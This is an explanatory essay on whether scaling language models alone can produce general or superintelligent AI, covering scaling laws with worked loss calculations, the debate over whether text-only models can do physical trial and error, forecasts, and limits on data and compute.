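# Whether scaling alone can produce general or superintelligent AI, and whether input-output models can do physical trial and error

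## The two claims and the terms they use

The scaling-only view is the claim that known methods of machine learning, given enough data and computing power, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. Its main support is that language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors, became far more capable as developers trained larger ones on more text. Some sceptics reply that a language model takes in text and gives back text, so it can recommend an experiment, but somebody else has to run it. A goal such as developing a new technology takes a great many experiments. Writers on both sides use the same few words in different senses, so part of the dispute is about what each claim means.

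### A battery material, from prompt to powder

The cathode is the electrode that largely determines how much energy a lithium-ion battery holds. In *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI language model, to improve on NMC811, a nickel-rich cathode material used in electric cars. The prompt requested five new formulas at a time, with higher capacity and better stability, and a reason for each change. Ordinary software looked up each formula in two databases of known materials, calculated its theoretical capacity, and sent the failures back to the model with a hint. Repeated rounds produced 100 formulas, 89 of them distinct. Filters for electric charge and number of elements cut these to 20. A language model then compared the 20 in pairs for likely voltage, and the team kept the top three.

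People still had to do most of the chemistry. They made the three materials as powders, examined their crystal structure, and charged and discharged them. By the third cycle the new materials stored 174, 169 and 160 milliampere-hours per gram, compared with about 135 for NMC811 in the same tests. The first powder contained small amounts of unidentified impurities, which the team expected to reduce by adjusting the procedure. Specialists then modified the best of the three in the laboratory and produced a lithium-rich variant that the model had not proposed, with 34% more capacity than NMC811.

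Three cycles are too few to show much about how a cathode ages, so this is an early result. It is still an unusually clear example of who did what. One of the seven "agents" in the system's design is a human, who frames the problem and does the laboratory work, although the abstract describes a "complete AI-driven cycle". The published procedure also has no step that returns laboratory results to the model.

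Other battery projects divide the labour in much the same way. In the University of Chicago's *"ElectrolyteGPT" can generate new formulations for battery development*, the model generates molecules and people test them as they would a colleague's suggestion. ESS News' *AI framework identifies five novel oxide candidates for battery hosts* (2026) reports that a team in New Jersey and New York used AI to pick out five promising oxides, then built a separate AI system to propose ways of making materials that nobody had yet tested.

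### How developers make and use a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a large model has many billions of them.

In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next. The average error is the loss, which for a text of N tokens is

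L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. Nobody writes rules of chemistry into the model. It picks up whatever chemistry helps to predict sentences about chemistry. As developers increase parameters, text and compute (the field's word for computing power), the loss falls along regular curves that researchers call scaling laws.

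Pre-training alone gives a system that continues text, which is of limited use to someone with a question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. RL works well for mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. These later stages used to take less compute than pre-training. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and overtake pre-training as the most compute-intensive part of the process. "Scaling" in 2026 therefore includes expanding these stages as well as adding text.

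After training, developers normally freeze the parameters. When a user sends a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. GPT-3.5 produced its cathode formulas this way. Developers can also use more compute on an answer by letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning first, or by sampling many attempts and selecting one. They can also give the model tools, so that when it requests a search or a calculation, software performs it and adds the result to the model's input.

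### AGI, superintelligence and open-ended goals

AGI usually means an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and divides human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind, not its sensors and limbs. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could therefore score 95% on a test of this type and still be unable to control a body or find its way around a real building. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a classification by Morris and colleagues at Google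 DeepMind, who hold that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for generality.

Other definitions do require physical abilities, or leave the matter vague. *Physical AI* (2026) sets "physical AGI" as its goal, a system that combines understanding and learning with reliable action in the physical world. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this phrase does not settle which tasks qualify. It could include nursing and plumbing. Their RAND report, which language models mostly drafted and the human researchers checked, also shows how much the wording matters. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation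 of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans, or large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks. For Genewein and colleagues, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A research field of that size would spend much of the decade in laboratories and workshops. Genewein and colleagues also require a superintelligence to excel in virtually all domains of human activity, though they leave forecasts about robotics outside their scope. Superintelligence therefore seems to include the physical tasks that a cognitive definition of AGI excludes.

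An open-ended goal is one whose steps nobody can list in advance. "Develop a better cathode" is open-ended, whereas "Give five formulas related to NMC811" is a bounded task. Nobody could know what impurities the first cathode powder would contain, or what to do about them, until the powder existed. Some definitions of AGI include open-ended goals. One that Sarma and colleagues list, which they call autonomous goal-pursuit, requires systems to form and pursue complex goals across many domains without a human specifying the methods.

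### Three strengths of the scaling-only view

"Scaling is enough" can mean at least three things. They run from the boldest claim to the most cautious:

- **(a) Text-only scaling.** More text, parameters and compute, with next-token prediction as the only training, will reach AGI.
- **(b) Full-recipe scaling.** The same will do it once developers add reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning, and scale those too.
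- **(c) Compute-led progress.** Compute is the main driver. New ideas are necessary, but they arrive along the way, partly because more compute makes them easier to find and test.

The essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, from the period when GPT-3 was the standard example, sets out the case for text-only scaling in order to attack it. The case is that next-word prediction is "AI-complete" and improves smoothly with scale, so enough scale gives AGI. "AI-complete" means that a system which solved prediction could solve every other problem in AI, since any question can be put as a text whose next words are the answer. The essay notes that even GPT-1 was already better than people at predicting the next word, yet was nowhere near general intelligence. Defenders must then say either that the limit of prediction is far enough above human level to answer any question, or that a model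 close to that limit would have developed the machinery of intelligent behaviour inside it. The essay responds to the first reply that a lookup table of text, if large enough, could also predict to any desired accuracy. The defence must therefore also assume that language models can get there with an amount of data and compute that somebody can actually supply.

Full-recipe scaling is close to what Sarma and colleagues call the "continuation and sufficiency" position, which holds that AGI needs the present approach at sufficient scale, with reasoning, retrieval and tools around the model and only incremental changes to its design. Compute-led progress is harder to define because forecasters usually multiply physical compute by the gains from better algorithms and call the product effective compute, so many new ideas already count as scaling. Genewein and colleagues estimate the algorithmic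 gain at about threefold a year, slightly more than the 2.5-fold growth in hardware spending.

Distinguishing between text-only scaling, full-recipe scaling and compute-led progress makes some famous disagreements look smaller. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that models which generate text token by token cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack an internal model of the world, sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects very powerful AI soon. Sarma and colleagues cite LeCun as a leading sceptic of present designs and Amodei as an example of a "scaling maximalist". But Amodei describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at coding and research help to build their successors, and this loop doesn't require the successors to use the same design. LeCun's objection applies directly to text-only scaling and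 probably to full-recipe scaling too. It mostly doesn't apply to compute-led progress, since the alternative he proposes is also a learning system. They still disagree about whether today's models can help to find the missing ideas, which some sceptics in the RAND survey of positions expressly doubt.

A single text can seem to take both sides. Genewein and colleagues report "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, including reinforcement learning and tools, is insufficient for human-level AGI. But they also list scaling as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and they regard much of what is missing, such as continued learning after training, as an evolution of current methods. Their position rejects full-recipe scaling but is compatible with compute-led progress. Separating these two senses of scaling does not resolve every dispute. Sarma and colleagues stress that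 people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The input-output argument

The sceptical reply from the opening seems to have no canonical statement. Several writers supply pieces of it, and the numbered form is a reconstruction from them:

1. **P1.** A scaled language model is a function from input to output.
2. **P2.** Open-ended goals require physical iteration, a repeated cycle of acting on the material world, observing the result and choosing the next action in its light.
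3. **P3.** Such a function can suggest the steps of physical iteration but cannot carry them out.
4. **Conclusion.** Scaling it, however far, does not yield a system that achieves open-ended goals.

P1 describes the model after training, when its parameters are frozen and it maps input tokens to output probabilities. More scale produces a different and better function, but it is still a function, which is why the conclusion includes the words "however far". No premise limits how clever the model may become, so a higher score on a reasoning test does not count against the argument.

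The closest single source for P2 and P3 is *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, by a physician who writes under the name chaotropy. The essay defines non-physical AI as a model that has no active sensors or robots and therefore "cannot run closed-loop experiments", and it argues that no amount of reasoning replaces a new measurement. Its best example is the engine that lifted the Saturn V rocket. Engineers ran roughly 3,200 full-scale tests to develop the engine, about 2,000 of them to fix a destructive interaction between the flame and the combustion chamber's acoustics. They judged each new injector plate layout by firing it.

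The essay qualifies its claim in two ways that the numbered version does not. First, it grants that pure reasoning systems will continue to master mathematics and programming. A long proof or a large program can also be an open-ended goal, with the trial and error done inside a computer, so a sceptic who follows chaotropy would restrict P2 to things like engines, catalysts and materials, and the conclusion would narrow accordingly. Second, the essay applies its ceiling only until somebody pairs AI with real-time measurement and experiment. The numbered conclusion covers only the model itself, not the model combined with equipment people might connect to it.

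The input-output argument is easy to confuse with the embodiment hypothesis. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the hypothesis that robots which learn by interacting with the real world are the only way to get a general agent that can reason about that world. On this view, a model without a body will reason badly. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues the contrary, that a notion of intelligence should not depend on any particular body, or on having one. The input-output argument does not require the embodiment hypothesis, because it would apply even to a model that reasoned perfectly about batteries but had no means of mixing a powder.

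For the same reason, the claim about physical trial and error is logically independent of the scaling-only view. If scaling produced a model with full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the scaling-only view would be right about AGI in the cognitive sense, but the model would still have no means of handling physical objects. Physical iteration doesn't require general intelligence, so it can go ahead even if scaling stalls well short of AGI. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool, another of chaotropy's examples, ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and chose each batch based on the results of the previous one. The two claims conflict only if AGI includes physical work, or if superintelligence has to achieve what a whole research field could achieve with its laboratories.

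## What scaling laws predict and how long scaling can continue

The view that scaling alone is enough grew out of a pattern that surprised much of the field. When researchers train language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, the loss falls along a curve smooth enough that they can use small training runs to forecast the loss of larger ones. Loss is only the average error in predicting text. To conclude that scaling will produce general intelligence, its defenders also need an argument that lower loss brings greater ability, and some reason to think that data and compute will not run out first.

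### From bigger models to more text

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute. In a power law, each tenfold increase in the input divides the loss by the same factor, so the results form a straight line on logarithmic axes. It advised developers to spend additional compute mainly on larger models. Under this advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's later model Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

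Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests with the same compute and a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

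Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for all their models. The loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point, which helped skew their advice towards larger models. Their curve was clean, but for about two years it encouraged developers to build models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

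Small experiments can still mislead researchers about scaling. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for scaling laws in models with as few as four million parameters. They found none when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size. A law became visible with 64 combinations but was accurate only with 256. They are optimistic about small experiments tuned this thoroughly, but warn that extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes more generally that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

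### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

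For Chinchilla, the penalty for size is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083. The penalty for text is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. The same calculation for Gopher, and for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
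| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Gopher's problem is easy to see here, since its penalty for limited text is five times its penalty for limited size.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the model in the last column needs 100 times Chinchilla's compute. The reducible loss, which is the part above E that scaling can remove, falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124, but total loss falls by only 6%. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and a perfect predictor would reach 18.5%.

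If developers divide the compute budget in the best way, reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is about −0.15 with these constants. Each halving of reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much.

The constants are uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed, and that rounding b to 0.28 had added to the error. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. These give a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla and about 1.89 for the hundredfold run, a 56% fall in reducible loss.

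The rate of return is therefore much the same as before, but the estimated minimum loss, E, has risen to 1.82. The original constants predict that the hundredfold run would reach a loss of 1.81, which no amount of scaling could reach under the new fit. Because the two fits disagree about the minimum, claims about how far today's models are from perfect prediction deserve little trust.

The re-estimate does support the practical rule from the Chinchilla work, about 20 training tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the guidance robust. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users has reason to train a smaller model on more text, because each answer then costs less.

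### Why predicting text might require reasoning

None of these formulas includes ability. The classic argument linking them to ability is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, written after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and had much the same design. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data.

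The argument follows a model's loss during training, measured in bits per character rather than per token as in the worked example. The loss starts at 8 bits, before the model has learned anything about text. It falls to about 5 as the model learns how common each letter is, and to 3 or 4 as it learns to spell. Once the model has learned which words tend to occur together, the loss is below 3, and at around 2 its sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, it produces passages that sound human for a few sentences. The essay gives a figure of about 0.7 for people.

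The remaining gap between the model and a person comes from patterns that are harder to capture. A model might describe a character as alive and ten sentences later as dead, or expect ice cream to melt in a freezer. Such mistakes are rare, so each one hardly affects the average loss. If a model cannot predict whether a sentence about ice cream will call Janelle "he" or "she", the error adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its loss. Subtler failures add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But to remove them, the model has to keep track of people, causes and intentions, which Branwen sums up as "The last bits are deepest".

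A model could in principle lower its loss by memorising instead of learning general rules. According to the essay, this works only up to a point. A table of sums is easier to learn than the rule of addition, so early in training the model memorises. But the internet contains far more sums than any table of reasonable size could hold, and at some point the rule becomes a more efficient way to predict them all. On this account, a big enough model with varied enough data has to learn the rules.

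Branwen had doubts about this argument too. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, but the same is true of various theoretical algorithms that would need a computer bigger than the universe. Branwen also worried that the necessary data might not exist, or that models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. After GPT-3, Branwen accepted the argument, because the model's abilities had grown so much with so little change in method.

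The essay appears to overstate how much the loss fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3. It gives losses of about 3.3 and 1.73, and uses the gains from this apparent halving to raise the question of what further cuts would bring. The first figure uses base-2 logarithms, but the second appears to use natural logarithms, in which GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3. If so, the loss fell by about a quarter. This slightly helps the essay's case, because the same jump in ability then came from a smaller improvement in prediction.

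The human benchmark is a more serious weakness. The essay suggests that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand what people understand, but GPT-1, as noted earlier, already predicted text better than people and understood very little. People can reason well and still be poor at estimating the odds of the next word. Passing the human level of prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason, and the argument has to rest on what a model would need to predict text much better than people do.

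Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a historical argument for a similar outlook in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He holds that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build in human knowledge to get a quick improvement. Then compute becomes far cheaper, and a more general method overtakes theirs. This lesson is about general methods as a class and gives no reason to think that next-token prediction is the last general method anyone will need, so it supports compute-led progress much better than it supports text-only scaling.

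Genewein and colleagues caution that although more compute allows more search, brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. Chess programs improved when they searched more cleverly, for instance by learning to estimate how good a position was without playing it out.

### Does lower loss make a model more able?

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), accepts most of the case for text-only scaling, including that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. He rejects only the claim that models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice. The important abilities might need ten times the compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times, and we can't tell which from the loss curve. They might even emerge only with a final reduction in loss too small to measure.

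Enthusiasts reply that GPT-3 was visibly smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thinks the usual tests could not show this. When a large model does better on a task that a prompt describes by example, it may have become better at the task or merely better at guessing which task is meant. BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper after some training on each one. Either GPT-3 had abilities that the prompts did not bring out, or making the model 500 times larger had improved it surprisingly little.

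He published the piece as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it even then. In it, he predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of what reasoning they had. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can check. The forecast was badly wrong about AI systems in general, but it could still be right about text-only scaling, since leading systems now also depend on reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools.

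*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* makes a related point with a joke that reaching the moon by ladder is a matter of funding, since a ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used. The essay also gives real examples of methods that did well and then stopped improving. Decision trees can correctly classify 45% of the pictures in a standard image test, but nobody can get them to 99%. The search method that beat every human at chess could not do the same at Go. These cases show that steady progress on an easy version of a problem is weak evidence about the hard version. They don't show that language models have a similar limit. The ladder comparison is also imperfect, because we know in advance why a ladder will fail and have no such knowledge about language models.

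Studies that measure loss and ability together give better evidence. Lourie and colleagues discuss two findings that seem to conflict. In earlier work, they found that as few as 39% of the tasks they examined improved reliably with scale. On some tasks larger models did worse, and on others performance fell and then recovered. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design.

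The two findings are compatible, because loss can determine what a model is able to do even if the relation is too complex to extrapolate. The condition about data is also important for the scaling-only view, because the old relation between loss and ability no longer applies if developers change the training text, for example by adding more code or mathematics. So the experiments support Branwen's claim that loss reflects something real about ability, but only for a fixed mix of text, and they don't show how low the loss must go for a particular skill.

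### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, with small models scoring near zero and larger ones doing well. Researchers call these abilities emergent and have argued since 2022 about whether the jumps are real. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill improves modestly and steadily.

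Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some apparent jumps are artefacts of this kind. Lourie and colleagues report that well-chosen metrics remove only part of the irregularity.

The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly or improve smoothly matters less to the question of whether scaling is enough than its prominence suggests. Someone who needs a working ten-step proof can't use one with only nine correct steps, so for that person the jump is real even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. But if the chance of getting each step right has been rising steadily, a forecaster can use it to predict when whole proofs will start to come out right. If no such smooth measure exists for an ability such as original research, then today's models' failures at research and their successes at other tasks are both weak evidence about whether larger models will be able to do it.

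### Why recent progress is hard to credit to scale

AI systems have improved quickly since 2024, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to scaling. Single tests are a poor guide to progress over several years because test questions leak into training data and, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Researchers therefore use "benchmark stitching", which puts results from many tests on a common scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, bases its Capabilities Index on this approach. Genewein and colleagues regard the method as a sound way to extrapolate ability across models and tests.

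An index like this measures how well the systems perform, regardless of the cause. Between one year's best model and the next, developers changed the size of the training run, the selection of text, the learning algorithms, the amount of reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. Because these all changed together, the trend in scores can't show how much each one contributed.

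The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came much closer to a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed little except scale. Gopher and Chinchilla provide the opposite clean comparison, because they used the same compute and the gain came entirely from dividing it better between model size and training data. Loss, calculated from the published constants, fell by about 0.06, and the exam score rose by more than seven points. On an index, this improvement would look the same as one from a larger compute budget.

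Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, finds the same difficulty in studies of systems that use search, tools and repeated attempts. A higher score on a larger budget does not show which resource produced the gain or which one to increase next. Some studies, for example, let a model generate 100 answers and count the question as solved if any one of them is correct. More compute may raise that kind of score, but a user receives a single answer, so the extra attempts help only if the system also has a good way to check which answer is right.

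Predictions made from scaling alone have a mixed record. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Branwen expected that continual learning from new experience would "just happen naturally" in models trained online. According to a later note in the text, research still supports this, but nobody uses it in practice. Branwen also expected the largest vision models to become robust to images designed to fool them. The later note lists this as not yet proven, because researchers had moved on to other work.

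### How long the text will last

The hundredfold run in the worked example needs 14 trillion tokens, and another hundredfold increase in compute would require 140 trillion. The carefully filtered text collections that Genewein and colleagues describe contain up to three trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

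The Hoffmann formula gives a rough estimate of how a text shortage would affect loss. If text stopped at 14 trillion tokens while models grew without limit, the penalty for model size would disappear, leaving the penalty for limited text. Loss would settle at about 1.78, and roughly 70% of the reducible loss left after the hundredfold run would remain. With the re-estimated constants, the share is just under half. Text-only scaling therefore has a limit that more hardware cannot overcome unless somebody finds more text or gets more out of each token.

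Developers can have models write training data, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. A more promising method is to spend extra compute on improving the output before reusing it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, used its neural network to guide a search, which found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training on those moves then improved the network. A language model can similarly attempt a problem many times and train on the solutions that pass a check. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

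That seems right for mathematics and programming, where software can check results, and for anything a good simulator covers. It is less clear for subjects where the only reliable check is slow or expensive. The method also relies on reinforcement learning and search, so defenders of text-only scaling cannot use it to support their position.

Reinforcement learning uses compute less efficiently than pre-training in one important respect. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. Harder tasks need longer attempts, so each bit takes more compute to obtain. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding partial progress. Still, the curves that Kaplan and Hoffmann measured are for pre-training, and reinforcement learning may not give the same return.

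### How long compute can keep growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Two are the rates given earlier, 2.5-fold for hardware spending and threefold for algorithms. The third is better hardware, which gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They call this figure conservative and stress that the uncertainty in each factor carries over to the product.

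Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, not counting algorithmic gains. At that rate, halving the reducible loss takes roughly three years with either set of constants. If tenfold annual growth in effective compute translates directly into lower loss, the time falls to about two years.

Spending is the factor whose growth is most likely to slow. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, it would end up about 9,500 times as high. Even an industry that began with only $20 billion a year would then be spending more than the world economy now produces. Spending growth must therefore slow within the decade, although a few more years at this rate are quite possible. Chips, energy and suitable sites for data centres also have to keep pace. Genewein and colleagues list all of these as possible bottlenecks but leave open how severe they would be, because useful AI systems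 would also bring in money for expansion.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would make current abilities available to almost everyone, but it would not by itself give models new abilities.

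### Whether better algorithms count as scaling

Algorithms contribute about 45% of the yearly growth in the 11.25-fold estimate, measured in orders of magnitude. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate for algorithms of sixfold a year for recent models, which would raise the share to nearly 60%. Without algorithmic progress, the total would grow about 3.75-fold a year, or roughly 550,000-fold over a decade, compared with ten-billion-fold at the rounded rate of tenfold a year. A forecast that scaling will continue at the present rate therefore relies on ideas that nobody has had yet for about half of the growth.

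This can arguably still be called scaling. Most of the gain has come from many small refinements rather than rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. These refinements have arrived steadily for years, and they depend on compute because researchers have to test them. Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final training run.

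Both points favour compute-led progress, but they don't support the view that present methods are already sufficient, because those methods must improve threefold every year. Researchers also measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach a result that an old method had already reached. This measure covers only known abilities, so it cannot show that further refinements of the same type would supply something current systems lack altogether, such as the ability to go on learning after training.

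### From AGI to superintelligence

Reaching superintelligence by scaling is easier if AGI already exists. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person. No single system would be cleverer than an able human, and the loss would not have to fall further. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence, and they suggest that the central question is whether anyone could sustain the growth in resources for long enough.

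This argument is plausible, but it makes the large assumption that copies of one model would make progress together as a research field does. A field advances partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes, whereas the copies share the same training. Genewein and colleagues themselves say it remains open how much more a group of identical models can achieve together than separately. They also point out that more computing is known to be ineffective on some problems, because the number of possibilities grows faster than any computer could. A billion copies would help greatly with work that divides into independent parts, but much less with a problem on which every copy gets stuck at the same place.

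### What researchers and forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most researchers doubted that scaling current methods would be enough for AGI, which agrees with the "relatively broad consensus" that Genewein and colleagues describe. Laboratory leaders are generally more optimistic. According to Sarma and colleagues, some expect AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets and models based on compute trends give central estimates in the 2030s.

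Like LeCun's and Amodei's, these positions conflict less than they appear to. The survey question covers full-recipe scaling at most, while the leaders predicted when AGI will arrive by any route.

Neither group's record justifies deferring to it. Many researchers expected GPT-3 to run into diminishing returns, and it did not. The median expert forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between surveys only one year apart. Laboratory leaders see unpublished results, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose future they predict. Forecasts based on compute trends avoid that conflict of interest, but they depend on an assumed relation between compute and ability, so their agreement with the optimists is not independent evidence that scaling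 is enough.

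## Whether scaled models learn quickly and handle unfamiliar problems

Even a language model with very low loss would have to learn from results nobody has written about, such as an unexpected powder in the furnace, if it directed chemical experiments. Several well-known researchers think language models are bad at this and that making them larger won't help much. If they are right, scaling alone probably won't produce general or superintelligent AI, and plans to put such a model in charge of a laboratory probably won't work either.

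### What it means to learn well

Generalisation means performing well on problems unlike those in the training data. A driver who has practised only in dry weather and copes with the first snowfall has generalised. Sample efficiency refers to how few examples or trials a learner needs to learn a skill. A teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice is very sample-efficient. Continual learning means updating one's knowledge while working. A taxi driver who discovers in the first month which streets flood, and still avoids them a year later, is learning continually.

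A system can have one of these abilities without the others. AlphaZero plays well in chess positions it has never seen, so it generalises within chess. But it needed millions of practice games, and it doesn't learn from its losses once training ends.

Every physical trial takes time. The mobile robot in Liverpool ran 86 experiments a day, so a learner that needed a million trials would keep it busy for about 32 years. A system that generalises well can carry over more from earlier work and so needs fewer new trials. Continual learning would let it use the result of trial 20 in trial 500.

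### Sutskever's doubts about scale

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why models that do so well on hard tests are so unreliable in use. Sutskever replied that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental problem. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

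Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. Developers choose the exercises for reinforcement learning, and he suspects that the tests the public will use to judge the model influence their choices. Scores on those tests then rise faster than general ability.

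One reply is that people learn quickly because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. But people also learn programming from little data, and their distant ancestors didn't program, so he infers that the brain has a better method of learning. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because programming draws on language and planning, which are much older than computers. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, in which case part of the human advantage would come from scale.

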